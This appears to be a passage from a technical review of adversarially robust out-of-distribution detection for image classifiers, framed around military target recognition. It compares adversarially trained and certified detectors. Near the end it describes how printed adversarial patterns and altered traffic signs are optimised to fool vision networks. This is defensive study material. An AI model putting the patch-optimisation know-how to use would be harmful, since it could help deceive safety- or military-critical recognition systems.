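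| Familiar images | ATD, no attack | ATD, attacked | RODEO, no attack | RODEO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.943 | 0.691 | 0.932 | 0.695 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.877 | 0.548 | 0.881 | 0.647 |

RODEO has a real advantage on CIFAR-100 but a negligible one on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack lowered RODEO's CIFAR-10 result only to 0.690. The longer attack also barely changed ATD's result from the original paper, which suggests that the first attack was already near its limit.

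It isn't an independent check, however, because three of ATD's inventors also worked on RODEO. The strong results for ATD and RODEO come from one university. Outsiders have attacked ALOE, ATOM and OSAD, and all three did poorly. Stoica and colleagues, who aren't connected to the ATD and RODEO teams, suggest that ALOE or ATOM might still be needed against attacks too strong for ROSS, but their experiments include neither.

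The RODEO comparison also covers ALOE and ATOM, but its CIFAR-10 figures for them are hard to trust. It lists ALOE at 0.978 without an attack and 0.050 with one, and ATOM at 0.827 and 0.244. Azizmalayeri and colleagues had found roughly the opposite, so the comparison may have swapped the two methods' figures.

### Whether the training outliers resemble the real ones

Mirzaei and colleagues use a simple model to explain why the choice of outliers matters. Suppose familiar objects have an average score of 0 on some feature and the novel objects met in use average 4, each group with a standard deviation of 1. The detector learns a boundary halfway between the familiar objects and the training outliers. An attacker can shift any object's score by 0.5.

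| Average of the training outliers | Boundary | Attacked novel objects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (same as in use) | 2 | 7% |
| 6 | 3 | 31% |
| 8 | 4 | 69% |

If the training outliers are too easy, the boundary ends up too far from the familiar objects, and the detector accepts harder novel objects as familiar. The detector would still reject few familiar objects, so testing it only on familiar images would not reveal the problem.

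The direction of the training outliers matters as well as their distance. If they all lie in one direction, the detector in this model accepts every object on the opposite side. An opponent who chooses what to build can look for directions that the outliers don't cover. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that spreading the outliers evenly in all directions removes the worst case, provided that the groups are tightly clustered.

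The experimental results agree with the model. The researchers trained the same detector with different outliers. Each detector had to tell one kind of familiar image from everything else, and the attack altered both groups. The figures below are AUROC under attack.

| Familiar images | Noise as outliers | ImageNet as outliers | RODEO's outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one class at a time | 0.152 | 0.693 | 0.702 |
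| Handwritten digits, one at a time | 0.116 | 0.428 | 0.946 |
| CT scans of heads | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.686 |
| Covid-19 chest images | 0.000 | 0.234 | 0.583 |
| Industrial products | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.149 |

Ordinary photographs from ImageNet were nearly as good as RODEO's purpose-made outliers for CIFAR-10, but they were almost useless for CT scans, even though the attack on the scans was only a quarter as large, at 2/255. Radar and infrared images also look quite unlike web photographs, so a military developer who used public photographs as outliers might see a similar failure. RODEO did much better on the scans, but its generator and CLIP were both trained on ordinary pictures, and it is unclear whether they could produce a convincing radar image of an unfamiliar vehicle. Results on industrial images show that the method can fail on close inspection tasks, where the novel image may differ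 from the familiar one by a scratch or a missing part.

Another experiment by Mirzaei and colleagues is closer to target recognition. They randomly split the classes of a single dataset, treating 60% as familiar and 40% as novel, much as radar researchers hold out some of the vehicles in MSTAR. The familiar and novel images then come from the same source and differ only in what they show.

On CIFAR-10, ATD's AUROC was 0.490 before any attack, no better than chance, and ALOE's was 0.524. An undefended vision transformer reached 0.968 on the same task, but an attack reduced it to 0.016. RODEO scored 0.796 without an attack and 0.627 with one; on CIFAR-100, its score fell from 0.641 to 0.353. ATD's good results with other sources of novel images are therefore weak evidence that it could tell an enemy vehicle from a similar civilian one.

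### Whether the budget matches the opponent's

Adversarial training prepares a network for perturbations up to a fixed size, but an attacker may use larger ones. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues halved the attack budget from 8/255 to 4/255, ATD's AUROC with altered novel images rose from 0.862 to 0.919. This suggests that detection declines gradually as the attack grows. But the detectors had trained at 8/255, so both attacks were within the range they had trained for. An attack at 16/255 would be more informative, and an attacker with access to the stored image has no particular reason to stop at 8/255.

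The difficulty also grows with the variety of the images. When Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, was the familiar set and the novel images were altered at 4/255, ATD's AUROC was 0.781 and ALOE's, using the softmax score, was 0.080. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that adversarially trained classifiers keep less than 20% accuracy on this dataset at 8/255. Even if a detector resisted attacks of that size, the classifier would still mislabel most of the altered familiar images.

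Paint, netting and printed patterns are a different kind of change, which none of these training objectives includes. They can alter some pixels completely and leave the rest alone.

### The cost on unaltered images

With a small perturbation budget, adversarial training only slightly reduces performance on unaltered images. ALOE at 1/255 classified 93.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.1% for an ordinary network, and accepted 5.5% of unaltered novel images, compared with 4.5% for ordinary outlier exposure. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, from 75.3% to 71.6%.

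At 8/255, the drop in performance on unaltered images is harder to dismiss. ATD's AUROC on these images is 0.943, compared with 0.995 for the vision transformer. This means that ATD wrongly scores a novel image above a familiar one in about 1 pair in 18, while the transformer does so in 1 in 200. Adversarial training does not account for the whole difference, because the transformer is also a larger network with more training. The transformer is still the better choice if no attacks are expected.

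Mirzaei and colleagues call a slight loss on clean images acceptable. RODEO averaged 0.837 over 11 datasets in the one-class tests, against 0.865 for a strong undefended method based on CLIP. The loss was much larger on some datasets. RODEO scored 0.615 on the industrial images and 0.786 on house numbers, while the best undefended detector scored 0.996 and 0.960.

Whether a robust detector is worth its lower accuracy on unaltered inputs depends on how often an opponent interferes. Suppose a robust detector accepts 30% of ordinary novel vehicles and 50% of altered ones, while an undefended detector accepts 10% and 100%. The robust one lets through fewer false targets only if more than 2 in every 7 novel vehicles are altered, because below that share its extra mistakes on ordinary vehicles outnumber the altered ones it catches. Accepting one altered vehicle could do more harm than accepting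 many ordinary ones, in which case the choice depends on the harm from each error rather than on AUROC.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Stoica and colleagues object that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and that a detector can no longer simply be added to a trained network. On one consumer graphics card, ATD took about 9 hours to prepare its features and 5 hours to train. ROSS increased the processing time per image from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. These timings are for tiny photographs, and a sensor without a graphics processor might not be able to score 25 noisy copies in parallel.

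### What the classifier does during the attack

Azizmalayeri and colleagues come closest to measuring the classifier and the detector at once. For OSAD and ATD, they attacked each component separately and recorded how both performed under each attack. They altered only in-distribution images, all from CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Method | Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Detection AUROC |
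|---|---|---|---|
| OSAD | Classifier | 41.9% | 0.813 |
| OSAD | Detector | 77.7% | 0.544 |
| ATD | Classifier | 62.2% | 0.918 |
| ATD | Detector | 84.7% | 0.837 |

Each attack mainly damaged the component it targeted. An attack on both together might do more damage, but the researchers did not run one. Because the images were familiar, the table covers inlier attacks and ordinary misclassification, but not what label an altered novel image receives once the detector has accepted it.

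The tests of ALOE and RODEO leave the same question open. The attack used on RODEO is designed only to lower the logit of the extra class. Suppose an image of a tractor has logits of 2.0 for tank, 1.9 for carrier, 1.8 for truck and 5.0 for the extra class. If an attack lowers the extra class's logit to −3.0 and leaves the rest unchanged, the detector accepts the image, but "tank" has a probability of only 0.37. An attack that also raised the tank logit by 4 would increase that probability to 0.97. Both attacks would count equally in the AUROC, although only the second would show the operator a false target with high confidence.

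## Detectors with a mathematical guarantee

Adversarial training prepares a detector for the perturbations that PGD finds, but a better search may find others. A certificate replaces the search with a proof. For one novel image $z$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, the proof gives a ceiling $u(z)$ on the model's confidence:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \max_k \, p_k(z+\delta) \;\le\; u(z)$$

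If $u(z)$ is 0.6 for a picture of a tractor, no change within the budget can raise any class's probability above 0.6. A softmax detector with a threshold of 0.8 rejects every altered version, so none can cause a joint failure. This holds no matter what the attacker knows or how long they search. But the bound applies only to that picture, so another picture of the same tractor needs its own calculation.

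### Interval bound propagation

Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a network of useful size. Interval bound propagation (IBP) finds an upper bound with little computation by replacing each pixel value with an interval and bounding the values each later unit could take. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) used IBP to certify OOD detectors.

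A linear layer computes $Wx + b$. Suppose input $j$ lies within $r_j$ of a centre $\mu_j$, so that $x_j = \mu_j + t_j$ with $|t_j| \le r_j$. Output $i$ is then

$$\sum_j W_{ij}\,\mu_j + b_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\,t_j$$

The last sum reaches its maximum, $\sum_j |W_{ij}|\, r_j$, when every $t_j$ has magnitude $r_j$ and the same sign as its weight. The output interval therefore has centre $W\mu + b$ and radius $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights.

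ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval. An interval from −0.3 to 0.8 becomes one from 0 to 0.8.

For example, a tiny network with two input pixels and no biases has an output $g$, which gives the probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$ that the image is familiar. The pixels are 0.5 and 0.2, and the perturbation budget is 0.1.

| Quantity | Weights | Centre ± radius | Interval |
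|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | – | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Second pixel | – | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| First hidden unit | 1, −1 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Second hidden unit | 2, 1 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| Output | 1, −2 | −2.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 to −1.3 |

Both hidden intervals are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The unaltered image has an output of −2.1 and a probability of 0.11. Since no permitted change can raise the output above −1.3, the probability cannot exceed 0.21.

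The true maximum is slightly lower. The output equals $-3x_1 - 3x_2$ within these intervals, so its maximum is −1.5, a probability of 0.18, when the pixels are 0.4 and 0.1. IBP overestimates because it lets each hidden unit take its worst value separately. The first unit reaches 0.5 only if the first pixel is 0.6, while the second falls to 0.9 only if that same pixel is 0.4.

Such overestimates tend to build up from layer to layer, so for a deep network with standard training, the upper bound is usually too high to rule anything out.

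### Training on the bound

Like ALOE, Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on sample outliers. But GOOD penalises the IBP upper bound on confidence, which covers every perturbation in the budget, instead of the confidence at the worst perturbation that PGD finds.

For each pair of classes, IBP limits how far one logit can rise above the other. If $a$ is the largest of these limits, the confidence cannot exceed $e^a/K$. With ten classes, $a = 1$ gives a ceiling of 0.27, and $a = 0$ gives 0.10, the lowest possible. GOOD's loss on an outlier is

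$$\log\left(\frac{a^2}{2} + 1\right)$$

Early in training, $a$ can be very large, but the logarithm keeps it from overwhelming the classification loss. Even $a = 1000$ gives a loss of only 13.

The method had a problem on CIFAR-10 because the sample outliers, a large collection of web images, included pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. A network that must stay uncertain about a cat labelled as an outlier also becomes less certain about the cats in CIFAR-10. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore made GOOD80, which applies the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of outliers with the lowest bounds, whereas GOOD100 applies it to all of them.

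### A certified gate in front of an ordinary classifier

GOOD must certify the whole classifier, which restricts it to fairly shallow networks, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy is about 90%. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this restriction with a method called ProoD. A small certified network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an image is familiar. A separate classifier of any design gives class probabilities $\hat p_k(x)$, and the system combines the two:

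$$p_k(x) = q(x)\,\hat p_k(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

If the discriminator is sure that the image is novel, every class gets $1/K$, whatever the classifier's output.

The certificate needs only two steps. A probability can't exceed 1, so $p_k(x)$ is at most $q(x) + (1-q(x))/K$. This expression increases with $q(x)$, so if IBP shows that $q$ stays at or below $Q$ throughout the budget, then

$$p_k(z+\delta) \le Q + \frac{1-Q}{K}$$

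With $Q = 0.21$ from the example and ten classes, the ceiling is 0.29. With only three classes, such as tank, carrier and truck, it rises to 0.48, because even total uncertainty gives each class a probability of one third. The proof assumes the attacker has already made the classifier completely certain of the wrong class, so it covers attacks on both components together.

As trained, the discriminator gives many familiar images a low $q$, because its training treats half of all inputs as novel and assumes the worst perturbation of each one. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant $\Delta$ to its output. On CIFAR-10 they chose $\Delta = 3$, which multiplies the estimated odds that an image is familiar by about 20. The correction restores ordinary performance but greatly weakens the guarantee. In the example, the output limit rises from −1.3 to 1.7, $Q$ from 0.21 to 0.85, and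 the ceiling on confidence from 0.29 to 0.86.

Meinke and colleagues normally fix the discriminator before training the classifier, so that the classifier can adapt to it. They also tried adding the discriminator to a classifier that was already trained, which would suit a system already in use. The certificate still works in that case, but it is weaker.

### Guarantees far from the training data

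Bitterwolf and colleagues describe and test CCU (certified certain uncertainty), a method that keeps a ReLU network from growing more confident far from its training data. CCU adds two density models, which estimate how common an image like $x$ is among familiar images and among outliers. As $x$ moves away from the training data, the familiar density becomes negligible compared with the outlier density, and the class probabilities approach $1/K$ for $K$ classes.

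CCU also gives a ceiling for a region around an image. If the ratio of the familiar density to the outlier density is at most $b$ everywhere in the region, then

$$\max_k p_k \le \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1+Kb}{1+b}$$

With ten classes, this is 0.18 for $b = 0.1$ and 0.92 for $b = 10$.

However, CCU measures the region with a Mahalanobis distance, which is a poor fit for a per-pixel budget. A change of 0.01 to each of 3,072 values has a Euclidean size of 0.55, and the Mahalanobis region has to be larger still to contain every combination of such changes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the resulting confidence ceilings useless because, even for pure noise, they were higher than the network's highest confidence on any familiar test image. CCU's guarantee therefore applies to images far from the training data and gives little protection against small changes to a picture of a tractor.

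ProoD's guarantee far from the data comes from requiring all of the discriminator's final weights to be negative. The last hidden layer uses ReLU, so its values are never below zero. If any of them keeps growing as an image is multiplied by larger and larger factors, the output falls without limit and the confidence approaches $1/K$. The theorem requires this growth, which occurred in every case Meinke and colleagues checked. The example network doesn't meet the requirement for negative weights, because its first output weight is 1.

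### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify networks too deep for IBP. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's outputs. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the average can't change much. If $G(x)$ is the average probability of a class and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, then a change of Euclidean size $r$ obeys

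$$G(x+\delta) \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(G(x)\big) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. For an average of 0.10, noise of 0.25 and a change of size 0.25, the ceiling is 0.39. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) uses smoothing to certify anomaly detectors for time series.

This guarantee is small in terms of pixel changes. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 gives a Euclidean size of 0.22 and a ceiling of 0.34. At 8/255, the size is 1.74 and the ceiling is nearly 1. More noise would raise the certified size, but *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) points out that heavy noise hides the features that make an object anomalous.

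Many detector scores, such as energy, have no fixed upper limit, so this bound does not cover them. Median smoothing, the technique behind ROSS, can certify them. If the change is no larger than $\sigma$, the altered image's median noisy score cannot exceed the 84th percentile of the original's noisy scores. Stoica and colleagues report measured robustness for ROSS but no certificate.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these ideas in a system called DISTRO. DISTRO keeps ProoD's discriminator, so it inherits ProoD's per-pixel certificate. It also puts a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, in front of the classifier to clean each image in one step.

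Franco and colleagues also derive a smoothing bound that applies to any classifier. If the top average probability $p$ is above one half, then

$$\max_k G_k(x+\delta) \le p + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p) \quad\text{for}\quad \|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $p = 0.6$ and their noise level of 0.12, the ceiling is 0.80, but only for changes of Euclidean size up to 0.03. A change of that size, spread evenly over a whole CIFAR image, alters each value by less than a fifth of a brightness level. Above $p = 0.67$ the ceiling exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out.

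Images with $p$ of one half or less get no certificate under this rule, and Franco and colleagues score them 0 when calculating detection rates. For a novel image, 0 is the best possible score, so the calculation counts a missing proof as a perfect rejection. It also replaces the scores of familiar images with their upper bounds. The resulting "guaranteed" figures, such as 0.890 for DISTRO on CIFAR-10, are therefore not lower bounds on performance under attack.

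### Guaranteed AUROC

Worst-case AUROC is the AUROC after every novel image is changed in the most damaging way the budget allows. Nobody can compute it exactly for these networks, but researchers can bound it from both sides. The AUROC measured under an attack is an upper bound, because a better attack might lower it further. Guaranteed AUROC is a lower bound, calculated by replacing each novel image's score with the certified upper bound on that score.

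Suppose three familiar images score 9.0, 7.5 and 6.0. An attack raises the scores of two novel images to 7.2 and 5.0, and the ceilings on those scores are 8.0 and 6.5. The familiar image scores higher than the attacked novel image in five of the six comparisons, so AUROC under the attack is 0.83. It scores higher than the novel image's ceiling in three of the six, so guaranteed AUROC is 0.50. The worst-case AUROC lies between these two values.

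The table gives results for altered novel images and unaltered familiar ones. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains nine groups of animals. A budget of 0.01 is about 2.6 of the 255 brightness levels.

| Method | Familiar images | Novel images | Budget | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD100 | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
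| GOOD100 | Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 98.7% | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| GOOD80 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 95.0% | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.01 | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 77.2% | 0.766 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
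| ProoD | Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 0.01 | 97.3% | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| ProoD | Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 0.01 | 97.3% | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |
| DISTRO | CIFAR-10 | Average of several sets | 0.01 | 95.5% | 0.987 | 0.832 | 0.595 |

The guarantee is strong when the two groups look very different. A network for house numbers can provably tell them from animals and vehicles at a perturbation budget of almost 8/255. The guarantee is much weaker for letters and digits, which look more alike. GOOD100 separates them very well without an attack, but its guaranteed AUROC is only 0.033. An attack lowers the AUROC to 0.538, so the true worst case for letters is somewhere between 0.033 and 0.538.

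ProoD's results have almost no gap between the proven bound and the performance measured under attack, so a stronger attack or a tighter proof could hardly change its result on CIFAR-100 images. Altered images from CIFAR-100 really do outscore ordinary familiar images more often than not.

ProoD's guarantee is nearly useless at a practical threshold, one that accepts 95% of familiar images. There, the certificate limits the share of altered CIFAR-100 images accepted to 99.9%, and attacks got 99.7% accepted. The least confident 5% of familiar images score so low that almost every altered novel image can score higher. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees at this threshold cannot yet be achieved.

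The discriminator alone does better under attack than the full ProoD system. In the Restricted ImageNet test, it provably accepts at most 63.7% of altered car photographs. But it also accepts 51.7% of unaltered ones, while the full system accepts none. The ordinary classifier provides the good performance on unaltered images and the discriminator provides the guarantee, but the combined system doesn't keep both at the usual threshold.

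In the same comparison, DISTRO's denoiser raised AUROC under attack from ProoD's 0.642 to 0.832. Guaranteed AUROC stayed at about 0.595, so the improvement may be real but is unproven. Franco and colleagues note that the denoiser's randomness disturbs gradient estimates and makes standard attacks much less effective, so obfuscated gradients may explain part of the gain. The denoiser does help with altered familiar images. At 2/255, DISTRO classified 73.3% of them correctly, compared with 2.7% for ProoD.

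### Why a small guarantee can be worth having

A buyer might prefer ATD, which had a measured AUROC of 0.862 under attack at a perturbation size of 8/255, to a detector with a guaranteed AUROC of 0.461 at a third of that size. Defenders of certificates reply that a better attack could lower ATD's figure but not the guaranteed one. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also distinguishes formal guarantees from empirical evidence, which stronger attacks may contradict.

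The ATOM paper reported almost perfect AUROC under attack for networks trained against perturbations of up to 8/255. Meinke and colleagues attacked the released CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of only 0.01, and its AUROC fell to 0.144 on CIFAR-100 images and 0.086 on images of house numbers.

The results for GOOD80 show how much a measured AUROC can depend on the attack. Bitterwolf and colleagues' attacks reduced its AUROC on CIFAR-100 images to 0.482. Meinke and colleagues later attacked the released network with different methods and reduced it only to 0.639. The guaranteed AUROCs in the two papers were 0.423 and 0.425, a small difference that may come from the choice of test images.

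A proof can still contain mistakes, or the software may compute something other than what the theorem covers. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) audits a published smoothing certificate that discards low-confidence noisy copies before counting votes. The published theorem uses each class's share of the remaining copies, but its proof uses the share of all copies. If 400 of 1,000 copies remain and 320 of them are classified as "tank", that class's share is 80% in the theorem and 32% in the proof.

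A guaranteed AUROC can be checked against the AUROC under an actual attack on the same images, because a valid lower limit can't be higher than the attacked result. Yet in one of Franco and colleagues' tests, ATOM has a guaranteed AUROC of 0.976 for per-pixel changes and an attacked AUROC of 0.628. Either at least one of those numbers is wrong or they measure different things.

### Cases the certificate does not cover

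A certificate can't help with a novel object that the detector accepts before any attack. The certified ceiling on the score covers the unaltered image too, so it can't be lower than that image's own score. ProoD's CIFAR-10 system accepts 48.0% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images at the usual threshold, so an attacker who can choose among many real objects may not need a perturbation.

A certificate for one budget also does not apply to a larger change. Engineers can recompute the ceiling for a larger budget, but it rises. When the budget in the two-pixel example increases from 0.1 to 0.3, the second pixel can fall to 0, its lowest valid value, and the ceiling on the probability rises from 0.21 to 0.50. The true maximum is 0.35, so the ceiling has also become less precise. For ProoD on CIFAR-10, guaranteed AUROC with CIFAR-100 images falls from 0.461 at a budget of 0.01 to 0.392 at 8/255.

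A patch that completely rewrites a few pixels exceeds a per-pixel budget of 0.01, however small the patch is. IBP can handle a patch in a known position by letting the covered pixels take any value from 0 to 1. In the example, if a patch covers the first pixel, the ceiling on the probability becomes 0.60. An attacker can also choose the patch's position, so the calculation must cover all possible positions, and a 5 × 5 pixel patch has 784 of them in a CIFAR image. GOOD and ProoD certify only against small changes to each pixel, so their published figures do not apply to patches.

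An object that is not in any test set has no certificate until someone photographs it and runs the calculation. Its ceiling may be high, because training lowers the ceilings only of the sample outliers. GOOD and ProoD generalised to kinds of image they had not seen in training, but the results in the table range from 0.033 to 0.981, depending on the objects. The tests used only ordinary photographs and drawings of characters, not radar or infrared images.

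### From test images to future ones

Guaranteed AUROC combines a proof about each test image with an average over the test set. The proof covers only those images, so any wider claim depends on sampling. Suppose engineers certify 1,000 randomly chosen pictures of civilian vehicles, and 900 have a ceiling below the detector's threshold. They can conclude that about 90% of such pictures, give or take 2 percentage points, would resist every change within the budget. This is a reasonable estimate for pictures drawn in the same way as the sample, but it fails if an opponent looks for the other 10% and sends only those.

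Some methods give guarantees about future inputs directly, but they make a similar assumption. Conformal prediction, for example, returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) extends this to inputs that an attacker has altered within a set limit. The unaltered input must be exchangeable with the calibration images, which roughly means it comes from the same source. An image of a tractor is not exchangeable with a calibration set of tanks, carriers and trucks, and none of the labels is correct for it.

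Bitterwolf and colleagues mention another method that certifies a detection rate for a whole distribution of novel inputs. The guarantee holds only for that distribution, so an opponent can avoid it by changing which objects appear.

A guarantee about one error rate also gives little assurance about the other. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested a detector that learns during use and has a certified limit on false positives. As the attack grew stronger, the limit held every time, but the true positive rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

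### What the system can compute at run time

In use, the system receives an image $x'$ without knowing whether the object is novel or whether anyone has altered the image. It can compute a ceiling for all images within the budget of $x'$. But if the detector has accepted $x'$, the ceiling must be above the threshold, because it covers $x'$ itself. This is true for both a real tank and an altered tractor.

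A lower bound is more useful. If an attacker changed the original image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ to produce $x'$, then $x$ also lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x'$. Let $\ell(x')$ be a certified lower bound on the detector's score for every image in that range. The score of the original can't be lower than $\ell(x')$. The system could therefore accept an image only when

$$\ell(x') \ge \lambda$$

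Under this rule, if the detector would reject an object's unaltered image, an attacker can't get the object accepted by making a change within the budget. This holds even for objects that appear in no test set, and applying the rule doesn't require knowing whether an object is novel.

With a threshold of 6, for example, the rule rejects an altered tractor that scores 6.4 but has a lower bound of 5.1, and accepts a real tank that scores 9.0 with a lower bound of 7.2. But it also rejects a real tank that scores 7.0 with a lower bound of 5.6, and it still accepts a novel object if the unaltered image has a lower bound above the threshold.

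IBP produces lower and upper bounds together, and smoothing certificates can too, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026). But GOOD and ProoD train for low upper bounds on outliers, not for high lower bounds on familiar images, so the rule would probably make them reject many genuine targets. With ProoD, the rule would also have to use the discriminator's score, because the classifier is too deep for IBP to give a useful lower bound on the combined confidence.

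The amount of computation depends on the method. IBP takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the discriminator. Franco and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image for their smoothing certificates and accepted a failure probability of 0.001, because the average over a finite sample is an estimate. A sensor that must classify many objects per second could hardly run a network 10,000 times for each one.

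## Printed patterns and physical decoys

Certificates and adversarial training address small changes to a stored image. An attacker who can't edit that image has to change the scene instead, with paint, printed sheets or built objects.

A printed pattern exploits errors in the network. If a tractor carries a patterned sheet on its roof, a person still sees a tractor even if the network labels it a tank, and a better network could learn to ignore the pattern. A decoy reproduces what the sensor records from a real target, so an inflatable tank seen from a drone can look like a tank to a person as well as to a network. If the sensor records the same data for a decoy and a real target, no network can tell them apart.

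### Why a pixel budget does not describe a pattern

A printed patch replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the rest alone. In the earlier example of the combine harvester, changing all 3,072 brightness values by 8/255 raised the tank logit by 4.8. Suppose instead that a patch covers 10 × 10 pixels, or 300 values, that start at mid-grey. Each can now move by 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, so with the same average weight of 0.05 the patch can raise the logit by

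$$300 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 7.5$$

A tenth of the image therefore gives the attacker more influence than the 8/255 budget does over the whole of it.

A printed pattern has to survive printing, sunlight, distance and viewing angle, none of which affects a change to a stored file. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, built several of these limits into the search for a pattern: the colours that one particular printer can reproduce, the size of a flat panel on a vehicle, and the fine detail that a camera loses at altitude. Limiting the colours did not always weaken the pattern, so a defender can't rely on printing to defeat the attack. Six of the networks they attacked outline vehicles in an image using a fixed list of classes. Against three of these, patterns in the printer's measured colours did better than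 patterns in a generic set of colours.

To make a pattern last, the attacker searches for one that works on average over many simulated views. In simplified form, the search maximises

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_T\big(\tau_i(x + M\delta)\big)$$

$M$ marks the area that the attacker can print on, and each $\tau_i$ simulates one viewing condition by tilting, brightening or shrinking the image. Suppose one pattern yields a probability of 0.99 for the chosen class $T$ from straight ahead but 0.05 from the side, and another yields 0.80 from both. Their averages are 0.52 and 0.80, so the search selects the second pattern, even though the first works better from straight ahead.

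Patterns that must work for every vehicle and view are weaker than patterns fitted to a single image. Shrestha and colleagues computed both kinds, meant to stop a network from detecting a vehicle, and tested them on the same 24 images. Outside the area the pattern covered, patterns fitted to a single image removed 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels from the network's detection, while a single pattern for all vehicles and views removed only 6.5%. A picture in which a patch hides a whole vehicle may therefore show a patch that works only in that picture.

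### Traffic signs made from other objects

The best-documented physical test that starts with novel objects is in *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018). The test attacked a network that recognises 43 types of traffic sign and labels 98.5% of ordinary test images correctly. A separate program first finds circular shapes in the video and crops them. The network then labels each crop, and the system discards any label whose probability falls below a threshold.

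The researchers altered company logos and blank coloured discs to make the network report a traffic sign chosen for each object. They changed the logos slightly, and on the discs they filled shapes such as a star or a line of text with computed colours. In simulation, they applied 100 random changes of angle, brightness and size to each image. Unaltered logos received low confidence on average, and their labels changed from view to view. Altered logos kept the chosen label with high confidence. The blank discs received high confidence even before alteration, but their labels depended on angle and light, so an attacker couldn't have chosen them.

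Sitawarin and colleagues describe a defence that ignores objects whose label keeps changing as the car approaches. It filters out ordinary novel objects, but the patterned ones get past it because the attacker optimised them over many views to keep a stable label.

For the road test, the researchers printed the signs, fixed them to a pole two metres above the ground and drove towards them at about 16 km/h, filming from roughly 25 metres away. The success rate is the share of frames in which the program gave the sign the chosen label, counting only frames in which it found the sign.

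| Starting object | Frames with the chosen label | Average confidence when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Blank disc with a filled shape | 96.5% | 0.95 |
| Company logo | 52.5% | 0.95 |
| Real traffic sign, altered | 92.8% | 0.96 |

Sehwag and colleagues, a team that includes four of the same researchers, later reported 95.2% for the blank discs. Both numbers come from very few objects. Each row of the table averages two signs over three drives, and the researchers had picked those signs because they did well in simulation. Across all the logos they made, the chosen label appeared in 65.1% of simulated views.

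The attack also worked to some extent on a network that the researchers hadn't used to design the signs. On the same videos, this network assigned the chosen label to the best blank disc in 97.7% of frames and to the best logo in 32.7%. An attacker without a copy of the target network might therefore still succeed, although both networks in this test had been trained on the same collection of signs.

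Adversarial training cut the success rate of digital attacks from 85.7% to 11.4% for logos and from 54.3% to 2.5% for altered real signs. Attacks still succeeded more often with novel objects (the logos), a pattern Sehwag and colleagues later also found on CIFAR-10. Sitawarin and colleagues did not run drive-by tests on the adversarially trained network, so how well it resists attacks on the road is unknown.

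Another test used a printed sign that shows different pictures from different heights. A driver might see "turn left" while a lower camera sees "speed limit 60". In photographs taken indoors from 1.9 metres away, the network identified the sign visible from each height with a confidence of 1.0. The print is a decoy aimed at the camera, which records an ordinary picture of a real sign. The network reads that picture correctly, so adversarial training can't prevent the attack.

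### Patterns seen from above

Most tests on overhead imagery attack the earlier stage that finds vehicles in a wide scene, called the "object finder" here to distinguish it from the OOD detector.

| Test | View | Result | OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
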